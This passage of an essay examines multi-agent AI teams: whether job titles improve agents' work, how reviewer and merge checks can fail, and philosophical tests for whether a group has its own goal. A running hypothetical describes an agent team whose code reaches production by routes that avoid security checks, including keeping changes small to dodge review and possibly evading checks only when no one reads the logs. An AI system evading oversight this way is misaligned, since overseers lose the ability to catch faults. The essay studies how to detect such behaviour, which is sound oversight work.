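Both groups found that roles helped. Hong and colleagues rated programs from 1 (fails) to 4 (works as intended). An engineer agent on its own averaged 1.0, and an engineer with the two managers and the architect averaged 4.0. But every extra role also gave the engineer another document to work from, so the experiment measures the value of having requirements and a design at least as much as the value of titles. Qian and colleagues came closer to testing the labels when they removed the role descriptions from the prompts, which reduced the share of programs that ran from almost nine in ten to fewer than six in ten. They mention that a programmer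 whose role included a preference for graphical interfaces built programs with windows and buttons, while one without it defaulted to text commands. That preference is an instruction, and it would probably work just as well without the job title.

The method has changed little since. In Swarms, a framework in current use, an engineer gives each agent a name and a prompt that begins "You are", and sets the model on a separate line. The Swarms tutorial *Claude Fable 5* describes switching to that model as a single-line change. So an engineer can replace the model behind a "senior analyst" and keep the title, or change "junior analyst" to "senior analyst" and nothing else.

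### What can come with a title

Along with her title, a newly hired auditor gets access to the accounts, a list of things to examine and perhaps the right to refuse to sign. In *Anchoring Distributed Agency*, Boer and Sileno compare AI systems with institutions on this point. They observe that the architecture of a system with many parts also determines who has access to which information, who can do what, who has which duties to whom and who has to produce evidence.

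For a language-model agent, a title may come with instructions, tools, information the other agents lack, permission to change certain files, a different model, or the power to block other agents' work. An engineer can add or remove each of these without changing the title, and each has a different effect. A tool that runs the code can produce new evidence. A different model may make different mistakes. The power to block doesn't improve an agent's verdict, but without it even a correct verdict may have no effect.

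In some teams, job titles reflect real differences in the agents' tasks and powers. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes how 30,000 short-lived agents, all on Claude 4.5 Opus, translated a graduate textbook of more than 500 pages into Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. "Sketcher" agents wrote the definitions and theorems but left the proofs blank, and "prover" agents filled them in. One reviewer then compared the statements with the textbook, and another checked the quality of the code. Either reviewer could reject the work or return it for changes. New work entered the shared project only if both reviewers approved it, it merged without conflicts and the project still built. No agent could write to another's branch (its separate working copy of the code).

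Little is lost here when we apply McDermott's renaming test. If we call the reviewers G17 and G18, we can still say that G17 had the relevant chapter, had orders to compare the new statements with it, and could stop them from going in. This describes G17's powers, but we would still need to know how often it used them well.

### "There is a tester, so the work was tested"

Inferring a team's competence from its job titles is fairly safe for a human company, because an employer who pays a tester will usually notice if nobody tests anything, and the tester knows what the job involves. For an AI agent, the title shows only that somebody wrote "tester" in a prompt.

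The inference becomes sound if we add three facts that an engineer can check. The agent must have tested the version that the company released, since the coder may have changed something after an earlier test. At least one test must be able to fail if the work is wrong in the way we care about. And a failure must either hold up the release or bring in someone who can hold it up.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) sorts failures found in transcripts from several frameworks, including MetaGPT and ChatDev, into 14 types. In one case, ChatDev's checks passed a faulty chess program because they covered such things as whether the code compiled, but not the rules of chess. An agent had checked the program, so it was true only in a limited sense that the program had been "tested".

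One of the 14 types is disobeying the role. During planning in ChatDev, the "chief product officer" sometimes took decisions that belonged to the "chief executive". This turned out to be rare. Most of the teams that failed did so while their agents stayed in role, so good acting is weak evidence of good work. (The taxonomy describes how teams fail, and can't tell us whether a single agent would have done better. The models were also much weaker than today's.)

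People make a similar mistake about task names. The UT Austin course slides *Parallel subagents* list as a common misunderstanding the idea that two subtasks with different names are safe to run at the same time. An agent working on "login" and one working on "email" may both need to edit the same file.

### Inspecting the reviewer

Suppose that after the broken links, the company asks somebody from outside the project to find out what the reviewer's title was worth.

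| What might back up the title | How to check | What the inspector finds |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Read the role prompt | "Compare the code with the task list" |
| Information | Read the agent's whole context | The list leaves out the rule about old links |
| Tools | Compare the tool settings with the log | It can read the code but can't run it |
| Permissions | Try to make it edit a file | It can't change the code |
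| Model | Look up the model setting | The same model as the coder |
| Power to block | Make it object, and watch the script | See below |
| Track record | Give it changes with known faults | Nobody has tried |

The script merges the code whenever the reviewer writes the word "approve", even in an objection, so the reviewer has less power to block than it appears to. If it writes "I can't approve this until the old links work again", the code goes live even though the reviewer found the fault and explained it clearly. An inspector who only read the prompts would probably miss this, so it is worth making the agent object and watching what happens. The fix takes a line or two of code.

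The inspector could also test whether the title improves the review. She would take twenty old changes with known faults and show each one to two fresh instances with identical instructions, tools and files, one called "senior security reviewer" and the other "agent 3". If instances with either name miss about the same number of faults, the company can keep the title as a convenient name but stop counting it as a safeguard. She could then keep the title and add the engineer's original instructions to the context. Those instructions would probably matter far more than the title.

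### Whether an expert title makes answers more accurate

Researchers have often tested the effect of a job title alone, mostly on single models answering questions. Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2024), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, put 162 roles into the prompts of open models from four families and asked 2,410 factual questions. On average, the roles did not improve accuracy over a prompt with no role. Choosing the best role for each question would have raised accuracy considerably, but the researchers' methods of predicting that role did little better than picking one at random, which suggests that the successes were mostly luck.

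*Playing Pretend* (Basil and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results on harder questions, including graduate-level science. Telling a model that it was an expert in the subject generally made no reliable difference, but telling it that it was a layperson or a toddler often made its answers worse. This makes sense if the model is playing a character, since it can withhold what it knows but can't gain knowledge by playing an expert.

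However, giving a model a fitting role has sometimes improved its results. In *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting*, Kong and colleagues (2023) used this method to raise an early ChatGPT's score from 53.5 to 63.8 per cent on a set of algebra questions, and from 23.8 to 84.2 per cent on a puzzle about joining the last letters of words. They suggest that the role led the model to reason step by step. Current models usually do that without a role, so the gain has probably shrunk. On other tasks, a title might still affect what an agent pays attention to or how strict it is.

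Many engineers still believe in specialists. In *The Code Agent Orchestra*, the software engineer Addy Osmani says that an agent that handles only the data layer writes significantly better database code than a generalist working across the whole codebase. He may well be right, but he also points out that a single agent on a large project loses important details as its context fills up, and a specialist has much less to keep track of. If the specialist does better because its context is shorter, then an agent with a specialist's title and the whole codebase in its context would lose the same details as the generalist.

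A title can also be accurate and still have no effect on the other agents. Infobae's *Los equipos de agentes de IA logran más resultados que uno solo* (2026) describes research from Emory and Stanford universities in which teams fell short of their most capable member even after the researchers told them which one it was. The agents tended to compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's, and larger teams did this more.

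### A chief executive for a swarm

In 2026, Anthropic researchers tested titles in whole teams by having groups of 10 to 80 agents work for 12 hours on a browser-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the group shared a forum and a code repository. In one prompt, the researchers told the agents only to form teams and work together. In another, they named the teams to form, such as core programming, artistic direction and play-testing. In a third, they made one agent the CEO and told the rest to take assignments from it.

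The prompts made little difference. All three produced bad games, with baffling interfaces and a pace that no human player could follow. This is some evidence against expecting much from an organisation chart, but when every game is bad, a modest benefit from good organisation may be too small to see.

Changing the model mattered more. In groups of 80, agents on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 code changes respectively and left most of them unmerged, often because they conflicted. Agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged a much larger share, but largely by avoiding editing the same files. Only agents on Sonnet 5 edited the same files and still merged most of their work. The prompts for all of these groups described the same "core programming team".

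Better-designed roles sometimes help. When Cemri and colleagues rewrote ChatDev's role descriptions, its success rate on a small set of programming tasks rose from 25.0 to 34.4 per cent. The rate reached 40.6 per cent with a new workflow that gave the "chief technology officer" some power to block completion, since the agents repeated the job until that officer confirmed that the programmer had dealt with the reviews.

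*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that each worked for a different user and had to share something, such as a budget or a group food order. A designated leader and clearly stated priorities improved results when the agents shared a budget. For the food orders, the researchers used software to block agents from ordering until they had read their messages, which required no new title for any agent. This fixed more failed orders than running the task again did, so the improvement didn't come only from having another attempt.

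### The same job for a single agent

Much of the lead that Anthropic's multi-agent research system has over a single agent may come from the amount of text it processed. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* reports that the system uses about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. To measure how much dividing the work into roles helps, researchers have to give the single agent and the group a similar number of tokens.

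Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, gave single agents and four kinds of team the same tools and similar token budgets, in 180 configurations. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, teams with a coordinator did about 81 per cent better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the previous ones, every kind of team did worse, by between 39 and 70 per cent. A "planner" and a "coder" may thus help with one job and get in the way on the next, with the same prompts. (Nor is a high score the only thing to compare, since in another study that Infobae describes, teams beat single agents on business goals but behaved less ethically.)

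The best case for specialisation comes from an experiment that assigned no specialities. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents had a forum and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which findings were valid and new. Agents running Mythos Preview found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while independent agents, each told where to look, found 21 using 6.5 million.

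That is about 10 flaws per million tokens compared with 3. But roughly half of the flaws the swarm found were outside the core code that the independent agents were told to search, and within the core code Anthropic considers the two methods comparable for the tokens spent. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so a company that cares about security might want to run both.

The 45 agents in the swarm had identical prompts, but they built their own tools and came to concentrate on particular kinds of flaw. This is a good reason to judge specialisation from the work log rather than from the prompts.

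### What did the work in the proofs of 2026

The strongest evidence that large teams of agents can be highly competent comes from mathematics. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems.

In their early attempts, the agents made some progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Tianyi Peng, the researcher in charge, moved them to Prove2Me, a platform he and others built at DAPLab, a Columbia University lab. The lab describes the platform's key idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs (DAPLab, 2026). An agent looking for work could see what remained to prove and which results it could reuse. This was not a controlled experiment, and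 Peng also gave occasional directions, such as to finish a particular theorem soon. But a shared record directly addresses the agents' earlier problem of losing track of the project.

In November, Martin and colleagues removed Prove2Me and the human direction. They assigned just two titles, making one agent the "lead" and the other 999 "helpers". The lead was prompted to divide the problem and hand out the parts, and the helpers were prompted to expect work from the lead.

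This lead seems to have done the job its title describes. According to *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, the lead spent the first ten minutes setting up five database tables for tasks, plans, notes, subtasks and finished work. It then assigned 16 or 17 agents to each of the 60 statements they had to prove. After about 27 minutes, they had proved three. The lead set aside 47 that the helpers rated too hard for the time allowed and moved nearly all the agents to the other ten, which took about 70 minutes.

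Later the helpers increasingly created their own subtasks and started them without waiting for orders. The hardest part was the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, on which Andrew Wiles's original proof depends. One agent had put the chance of finishing it below 1 per cent. The lead assigned about 750 helpers to it. They broke it into a tree of 2,418 subtasks, up to ten levels deep, and finished it after 28.4 hours.

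The CEO in the game experiment had much the same authority over the other agents, and it made little difference, so authority alone can't explain the result. The lead had a newer model, and Martin and colleagues had already partly planned its job by supplying the 60 statements, the definitions and 47 proved lemmas (smaller results that a proof can build on) from September. The lead could also see within half an hour which statements the helpers had proved, because Lean checked each one. Nobody could check a fantasy game that way. There was no run without a lead, so we can't say how much of the success came from leadership and how much from the plan, the database, the model or the checker.

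A strict hierarchy looks unnecessary. Axiom Math, a company that builds AI for mathematics, had agents translate the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages, into Lean. A staff member told Mehta that the company imposed a loose hierarchy but the agents found tasks for themselves (*Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*). Humans had a larger part in the company's proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which originally took about 15,000 pages to prove. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes engineers and mathematicians directing dozens of agents for 24 days.

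All of these teams had Lean, which checks work very differently from another instance of the same model. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small program called the kernel applies fixed logical rules to every step. Programmers have written versions of it in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another. The kernel will reject a mistake even if a thousand copies of a model all make it, though the copies will have wasted time on it.

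Lean doesn't check whether the agents have proved what people wanted them to prove. Some agents on Left to Solve, a website where people set their agents to work on open problems, have produced valid proofs of wrongly stated questions, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend*. For Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic used a separate program to confirm that the statement matched the one in Lean's main library. Gloeckle and colleagues gave this job to their mathematical reviewers, whose errors Lean would not have caught.

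Software can sometimes be tested in ways that persuasion can hardly influence. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run. Their compiler can build Linux, which a bad compiler could hardly do by accident. But Gloeckle and colleagues note that critics faulted the project for relying on an existing compiler for one part of the job, so someone still had to check how the team had passed the test.

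For the password-reset team, the nearest equivalent to Lean is a script that requests a reset link, installs the new code and then clicks the link. It would have caught the fault regardless of the agents' titles, as long as whoever wrote it knew the rule about old links.

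## When a group of AI agents can be said to have a goal of its own

A group can do excellent work without having a goal. The belts and machines in a bottling plant fill thousands of bottles an hour, and nobody needs to suppose that the plant wants to fill them. If a belt jams, the bottles pile up and fall on the floor. We would start to wonder whether the plant had a goal if the machines began rerouting the bottles on their own.

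The password-reset team seemed to do something like this in the month when its code kept reaching the website by routes that avoided the checks. Whether the team was trying to avoid them depends on what it takes for a group to have a goal, and on evidence the engineer has not collected yet.

### Patterns worth betting on

Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) gives a general account of when a pattern is real. He imagines a grid of 900 black and white dots. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If the dots form five black bars with a few stray specks, describing the bars and then listing the exceptions takes fewer bits. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found that description.

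He thinks beliefs and goals are patterns of this kind in behaviour. One of his examples comes from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off at each tick depending on how many of their eight neighbours are on. In principle, somebody could build a chess-playing computer out of trillions of these cells, on a screen kilometres wide. An observer could predict it perfectly by applying the rule to every cell at every tick. But someone who realised that it was playing chess could take the intentional stance and predict its moves with a tiny fraction of the work, though they would occasionally be wrong.

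Dennett also says that people who bet on a real pattern, and allow for its exceptions when they choose their odds, will do better than chance.

### Interpretivists and realists about groups

Interpretivism is the view that something is a genuine agent if we can reliably make sense of it as one. The philosopher Deborah Tollefsen applies this view to organisations. In *Collective intentionality and the social sciences*, Tollefsen (2002) argues that certain groups are literally agents with beliefs and aims. In one of her examples, petrol prices rise, and we can predict that Ford will discount its large vehicles because we suppose that it wants to avoid losing money on them and believes that fewer people will buy them.

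Tollefsen's *Interpreting Organizations* requires more than predictability. An agent must also have a rational point of view, from which it deliberates and which carries authority and responsibility. Ford plausibly has such a point of view, but three AI agents and a script probably don't. So an engineer who uses the interpretivist test to predict what her team of agents will do shouldn't assume that the team can also be held responsible.

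Other philosophers hold an instrumentalist view, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality*. They think it is useful but strictly false to say that the Federal Reserve believes interest rates should stay low.

Christian List and Philip Pettit are realists about groups for a different reason from Tollefsen's. According to Fourie's *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026), List defines an agent as something with states that represent how things are, others that represent how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on both. He thinks that suitably organised firms, courts and states meet this definition, and that the social sciences couldn't make sense of their behaviour without treating them as agents. Manuel Velasquez replies, in Fourie's summary, that only individual people have real intentions and that groups have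 only "as if" intentions.

Tollefsen and List would often agree about a particular group, but they would examine it differently. Tollefsen, an interpretivist, would look at what the password-reset team does. List would also ask which parts of the team store its picture of the world and its aims, and whether either guides what the team does. The task list stores some of both, but the coder can ignore it, so it may not guide the team's actions.

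### Three consistent voters and an inconsistent group

A group can act on its beliefs about the world only if they are reasonably coherent, and voting does not guarantee that they will be. Suppose the engineer's three reviewers vote on whether the new code does what the task list says (p) and whether the old links still work (q). The code is safe to merge only if both are true, so the reviewers also vote on "p and q".

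| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Reviewer 2 | yes | no | no |
| Reviewer 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Every reviewer is consistent, but the majority accepts p, accepts q and denies that both are true. List describes the same pattern among three judges. If the engineer treats the majority votes as the team's beliefs, she can't use them to predict whether it will merge the code, because two of the beliefs together imply that it will and the third implies that it won't.

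A better way of counting votes cannot easily fix this either. In *Aggregating sets of judgments* (2002), List and Pettit prove an impossibility theorem. Roughly, if a procedure accepts every combination of consistent views the members might hold, and treats all members alike and all propositions alike, it cannot always produce a complete and consistent set of judgements for the group.

The group therefore has to give something up. The script could count only the votes on p and q and work out the answer to "p and q" itself. It would then merge the code, although two of the three reviewers think it is unsafe. The group's judgements would be consistent, but one of them would contradict what most members think. This is one reason for saying that a group can have views of its own. But here a line of code is enough to produce such a view, so the view shows very little about whether the group has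 a goal.

Moen, in *Redundant Group Agency*, also points out that members who care more about one question than another may misreport their views on the less important one. Reviewer 2, for example, thinks the code is unsafe. If it falsely votes that the code doesn't match the task list ("no" on p), p fails by two votes to one and the script leaves the code unmerged. The team now "believes" something that may be false and that most of its members don't believe. Moen argues that treating such a group as an agent won't help us predict what it does. Reviewers with no stake in the outcome have less reason to vote this way, but an engineer who tells one of them to keep unsafe code off the website may give it one.

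### Agents in a causal game

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) express the interpretivist idea mathematically. They ask whether treating a group as one rational agent predicts what it does when circumstances change, rather than looking inside the group for shared intentions.

Their models, called causal games, have two layers. The lower layer contains events, such as an action and its result. The upper layer contains the rule behind each event, such as an agent's policy for choosing actions or how actions lead to results. Researchers can change one rule and see which other rules change in response.

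They define an agent relative to a utility, which is a number for how good each outcome is. A policy is a best response if no other available policy would give a higher expected utility while all the other rules stay as they are. In symbols, policy s is a best response to circumstances c when

s ∈ argmax<sub>s′</sub> E[U | s′, c].

Something is an agent with utility U if its policy is a best response in all the circumstances that the model allows.

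This definition is far too broad. If U gives the same number to every outcome, every policy is a best response, so even a brick counts as an agent that is indifferent to what happens. Jørgensen and colleagues observe that this description makes no false predictions but no informative ones either. The same is true of Dennett's example of a lectern described as wanting only to stay where it is.

They therefore define a non-trivial agent, which must also respond differently to the same input in at least two sets of circumstances. An ordinary thermostat fails this condition. If somebody replaces its heater with a cooling unit, it will still switch the unit on when the room is cold and make the room colder. A person who wanted a warm room would stop switching it on.

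The condition is weaker than its name suggests. A device that changed its policy for no sensible reason would still count as non-trivial, because every policy is a best response to a constant utility. To exclude such a device, we also have to specify a utility under which some policies are not best responses.

### When one agent can stand in for many

Suppose we have a detailed model of a group, with a policy for every member, and a simple model with a single agent. To compare them, we need a way to translate outcomes in the detailed model into outcomes in the simple one, and changes to the detailed model's rules into changes to the simple model's rules.

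We can then predict the effect of a change either by making it in the detailed model and translating the result, or by translating the change and running the simple model with it. The simple model is faithful if both methods give the same probabilities for every change that the translation covers, including no change at all. A model that only matches past behaviour may fail this test as soon as somebody changes a rule.

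A group whose members all have the same goal is not necessarily one agent with that goal. Jørgensen and colleagues give a small example, adapted here to the password-reset team. The coder and the reviewer each choose between an old testing tool and a new one. If both choose the old tool, the result is worth 1 to each of them. If both choose the new one, it is worth 2, and if they choose differently, it is worth nothing. Once both use the old tool, neither can gain by switching alone, so they may never switch. A single agent that controlled both choices would switch. The one-agent model is faithful, however, if each member chooses as though it were moving first and the other would adapt. So whether a group counts as one agent can depend on how its members reason about each other, even if their goals stay the same.

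### A goal that neither part has

The paper's main example is an actor-critic system, a common kind of learning program with two parts, and the one-agent model fits it exactly. The critic's only goal is to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring. The actor chooses the action the critic rates highest. Neither part has the goal of getting reward.

Suppose the actor has two actions, A and B, and the world can end up in a good state or a bad state. Action A leads to the good state 20 per cent of the time, and B leads to it 80 per cent of the time. The good state pays a reward with probability 0.9 and the bad state with probability 0.1. An accurate critic will predict

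- for A: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26
- for B: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

and the actor will choose B. If the engineer now swaps the two states' rewards, the critic's predictions swap too, and the actor will choose A. A single agent that wanted the reward would choose B in the first case and A in the second. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the two models agree like this for all values of the four probabilities, so the one-agent model is faithful.

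A standard method for finding incentives, applied separately to the actor and the critic, suggests that neither has an incentive to influence the state of the world. The system as a whole does, because the state determines the reward. If the "state" were the mood of a website's users, a company that checked only the two parts could miss that its system had an incentive to change people's moods.

The proof covers changes to how actions lead to states and how states lead to rewards, but not tampering with the critic. If somebody forced the critic to predict 0.9 for A whatever happened, the actor would choose A and the system would stop pursuing the reward. The one-agent model has no critic, so it can't predict this. When we say that a group has a goal, we should therefore say which changes the claim covers.

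### Five countries and three ways to vote

Most real groups will fit a one-agent model only roughly, if at all. Jørgensen and colleagues measured the fit in a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country voted on how much to pollute, and each citizen's preferences took account of both their own country's pollution and the world's. The researchers reduced the citizens' preferences for pollution by varying amounts, as taxes or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels with a model that treated each country as one agent. They trained a neural network on 1,000 such changes to translate citizens' preferences into a country's, then tested the model on 500 new changes. They compared it with a baseline that always predicted the old levels.

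| How each country decides | Error of the country model | Error of the baseline | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens report their preferences, with payments that make honesty pay, and the country maximises their total utility | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| The median vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| One citizen, drawn at random, decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The first result is less impressive than it looks because adding up the citizens' utilities gives the same kind of formula that the model assumes for a country, so a perfect fit was possible from the start. The payments also removed the misreporting that worries Moen. The median result is more interesting because nothing guaranteed it.

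With a random dictator, a different person with clear preferences decides each time, so no fixed goal predicts the country's choices. The baseline also did badly, partly because nobody could have predicted the draw. The researchers made the example deliberately simple to illustrate their method, and it is not evidence about real countries. But it shows that the same citizens with the same preferences can behave like one agent or not, depending on how their votes are combined. In an AI team, the rule for combining votes could be a few lines of code that nobody thinks of as part of any agent.

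### Ruling out a goal

Overseers sometimes want to show that a group has no goal of its own. Jørgensen and colleagues prove one result of this kind. A group is not a non-trivial agent if three conditions hold: no member changes its policy when other rules change, the simple model keeps every detail of the information on which the group acts, and every change to the simple model corresponds to some change in the real group. In the bottling plant, for example, the machines follow fixed rules, so the whole plant can't adapt its policy either.

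I doubt that this result helps much with language-model agents, even though ordinary use doesn't change their weights. A coding agent with fixed weights still writes different code after reading a different error message. If the engineer leaves those messages out of her simple model, the team will seem to change its policy whenever somebody changes the checks, and the guarantee will no longer apply. If she includes them all, the model may no longer be simple. The researchers call the result a first example and hope for a more complete theory.

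### Riedl's guessing game

Another approach is to look for signs of a group agent in the record of its members' actions, without first naming a goal. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, had groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents play a guessing game. Each agent proposed a whole number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't see one another's guesses and didn't know the group's size. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten respond to "too high" by subtracting 5, the total falls by 50 and probably overshoots, so a group does better if its members respond differently from one another.

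Riedl asked whether the state of the whole group predicts its future better than its members do separately. One of his measures is

S = I(V<sub>t</sub>; V<sub>t+1</sub>) − [I(X<sub>1,t</sub>; V<sub>t+1</sub>) + … + I(X<sub>10,t</sub>; V<sub>t+1</sub>)].

Here V<sub>t</sub> is the group's error in round t, and X<sub>1,t</sub> is how far the first agent's guess was from an equal share of the target. I(A; B) is the mutual information between A and B, the number of bits by which learning A reduces our uncertainty about B.

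As a simpler example, suppose two agents each hold up a red or blue card at random, except that the first round determines whether their cards match in every round or differ in every round. Knowing whether the present pair matches lets us predict with certainty whether the next pair will, which is 1 bit of information if matching and differing were equally likely at the start. Knowing only one agent's card doesn't help us predict this, so S is 1 − 0 = 1. A positive score means that the whole carries information that its members don't carry individually.

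Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the first, the agents had only the rules. In the second, they also had a persona with a name, job and personality. In the third, they had a persona and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. When the results from all the groups were pooled, the evidence for a positive effect was very strong. But only about 3.5 per cent of the groups individually passed the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance, fewer than the 5 per cent or so that would pass by chance. The measure can therefore reveal a tendency across hundreds of groups, but the engineer couldn't use it to find out whether her own team had that tendency.

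In the third condition, the agents settled into more distinct roles, and sets of three agents gave more information about the group's next error. Riedl describes these groups as integrated and goal-directed. But the success rates of the three conditions did not differ significantly. A further analysis tested whether the instruction raised success through this kind of structure, and the result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.053).

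I think the experiment shows that the group has structure, but not whether it has a goal. The prompt gave every agent the goal of hitting the target, and Riedl chose to measure the group's distance from that target, so it would be surprising if the guesses were unrelated to it. The measure of structure can also be high without a goal. Riedl calls it a property of how parts and wholes relate, and mentions that similar structure arises in simple processes of contagion.

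S can also be low when the group has a goal. If ten agents always hold up cards of the same colour and all switch together every round, we can predict the next colour from any one card, so S is 1 − 10 = −9, even if the agents are switching to signal to a passing ship.

### A test with changed conditions

We can test whether a group has a goal by finding, and then creating, circumstances in which a description of the group's goal and a description of its parts give different predictions. The predictive gain of the goal description is how much more accurate its predictions are than those from the description of the parts.

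Suppose a slow security check applies to any change of more than 200 lines, and 18 of the password-reset team's last 20 changes were shorter than that. The engineer writes down two explanations. One is that the team keeps its changes short to avoid the check. The other is that, for reasons unrelated to the check, the planner assigns small tasks and the coder is prompted to make small changes. Both explanations fit the record equally well, and the engineer may never be able to tell which is right by reading more of the same logs.

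She then changes what triggers the check. Of the 20 earlier changes, 8 were under 100 lines and 6 left the login file alone, so the second explanation predicts about the same numbers in future. She writes down both sets of predictions before she runs 20 new tasks under each rule. The results here are invented.

| The check applies to | Goal description: changes that avoid it | Part-by-part description | Result |
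|---|---|---|---|
| Changes over 200 lines, as before | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Changes over 100 lines | 18 | 8 | 16 |
| Any change to the login file | 18 | 6 | 15 |

The first row doesn't help her choose, because both descriptions predict the same number. In the other two rows, the goal description is out by 2 and 3, and the part-by-part description is out by 8 and 9. The goal description's total error is therefore 5 rather than 17, a reduction of 71 per cent. If the last two results had been 9 and 6, the goal description would have been out by a total of 21 and the part-by-part description by 1, and she should have stopped describing the group as having a goal.

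She also needs a control, in which she keeps the 100-line rule but hides both the rule and the check's results from the agents. A team that relies on what it learns about the check to avoid it should now succeed only about 8 times in 20. If it still succeeds 16 times, there is another cause, perhaps that the new tasks happened to be smaller.

### Whether the goal belongs to the group

Even if describing a group as having a goal clearly predicts its behavior better than other descriptions do, that doesn't show that the goal is the group's own. We can predict that the car in front will stop at a red light, but only because its driver wants to stop. Some philosophers think all talk of what groups want works like this, and that when we predict what Ford will do, we are really predicting what its executives will do.

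The engineer can test this about her own team by comparing the group-level goal with a better description of the parts, one that allows each agent a goal. She could run the coder alone on old tasks from the planner, under the new 100-line rule. If 16 of its 20 changes avoid the check, the goal is the coder's, and she should start with the coder's prompt. But suppose only 9 changes avoid the check when the coder runs alone, and only 10 do when she pairs the planner with a coder that can't see the check's results. If 16 still avoid it when the full team runs, she can predict the team's behavior from the group-level goal but not from what she knows about the members separately.

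The overseer has to limit what the part-by-part description may use, or it will always predict at least as well as the description in terms of a goal. If she copied the whole team and ran the copy under the new rule, she could predict the original about as well as anyone could, without mentioning a goal. That would be like calculating every cell in the Game of Life. In a fair comparison, both descriptions use the same records from before the change and take about the same amount of work. These limits are also realistic, since an overseer will often have to predict a team she can't copy.

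### Goals made to measure

Critics may say that this sort of criterion is too easy to meet. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) explains that, in Dennett's view, any object counts as having goals if we can usefully predict what it will do by assuming that it will behave rationally.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, prove that every deterministic behaviour is the single best way to pursue some goal in some environment, and that usually many pairs of goal and environment fit. (A behaviour is deterministic if the same history always leads to the same output.) This is a more serious problem than the constant utility trick, which makes every behaviour optimal, because here only the object's actual behaviour is optimal. McGregor and colleagues doubt that we can tell agents from other things by asking whether their behaviour is optimal for some task.

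So finding a goal that fits what a group has already done proves nothing. But a goal made to fit may be as long as the record itself. Dennett considers somebody who tries to save space by giving each picture of 900 dots its own name. Naming every possible picture would take names 900 bits long, which would save nothing. "Avoid the security check" is four words long, and the engineer used it to predict what would happen under two rules that nobody had tried. She stated this goal beforehand, so she couldn't adjust it to the results. A thermostat fails this kind of test for "wants a warm room" once somebody has swapped the heater.

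### How much depends on the observer

A goal can depend on how we describe a group and still really be in the group. Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the same series of dots. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one with fewer errors and has to work harder for each bet. Both get rich. They choose which patterns to use, but whether those patterns make money depends on the dots. Dennett contrasts this with astrology, where people have got rich only by selling the patterns to others, not by betting on them.

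I find this convincing as far as it goes, but observers of AI teams choose what to measure and what to change, as well as which pattern to look for. An engineer who counts only how often code avoids the check won't discover that her team is also using more computing power every week. The actor-critic system pursues reward under one set of changes but stops when somebody tampers with the critic. Such choices affect whether observers find a goal, but that doesn't make the goal imaginary, and one experiment isn't enough to support the claim that a team has no goal of its own.

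### When two goals fit

Several goals may fit the same behaviour. Jørgensen and colleagues note that, as work on learning goals from behaviour has shown, behaviour doesn't in general determine what a system is maximising. Dennett accepts something similar about people. Two observers might interpret a woman's beliefs differently and predict her about equally well for many years, yet disagree about a momentous decision. He thinks that in such a case there may be no deeper fact about which of them has found her real beliefs.

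Testing the group under more changed conditions will often distinguish between the candidate goals. The password-reset team may be avoiding scrutiny, or it may only want to finish quickly, since the check is slow. The engineer can make the check instant and leave the 100-line rule in place. If the team is avoiding scrutiny, it should still keep about 18 in 20 changes away from the check. If it was only in a hurry, that number should drop back to about 8 in 20. The two explanations call for different repairs, and making the check instant is already the repair for a team in a hurry.

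Some candidate goals will fit the results of every test she can run. For example, "avoid the check" and "avoid the check unless a person is reading the logs" predict the same behaviour as long as nobody reads the logs. If the remaining goals would lead to the same behaviour wherever the team is going to work, she doesn't need to choose between them. If they would lead to different behaviour only in a situation she can't safely stage, such as one where the team controls the company's payments, her evidence supports both, and she should keep the more dangerous one in mind when deciding what to let the team do.

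## Cases where goal-directed behaviour appears only in the group

The engineer can find out what goal her team is pursuing by changing its working conditions. Nobody has fully tested the groups described here in this way, but researchers have compared some of them with single agents doing the same job, and outside investigators analysed more than a thousand of the agents' transcripts after one serious incident. This work provides some evidence about why the groups did things that their members would probably not have done alone.

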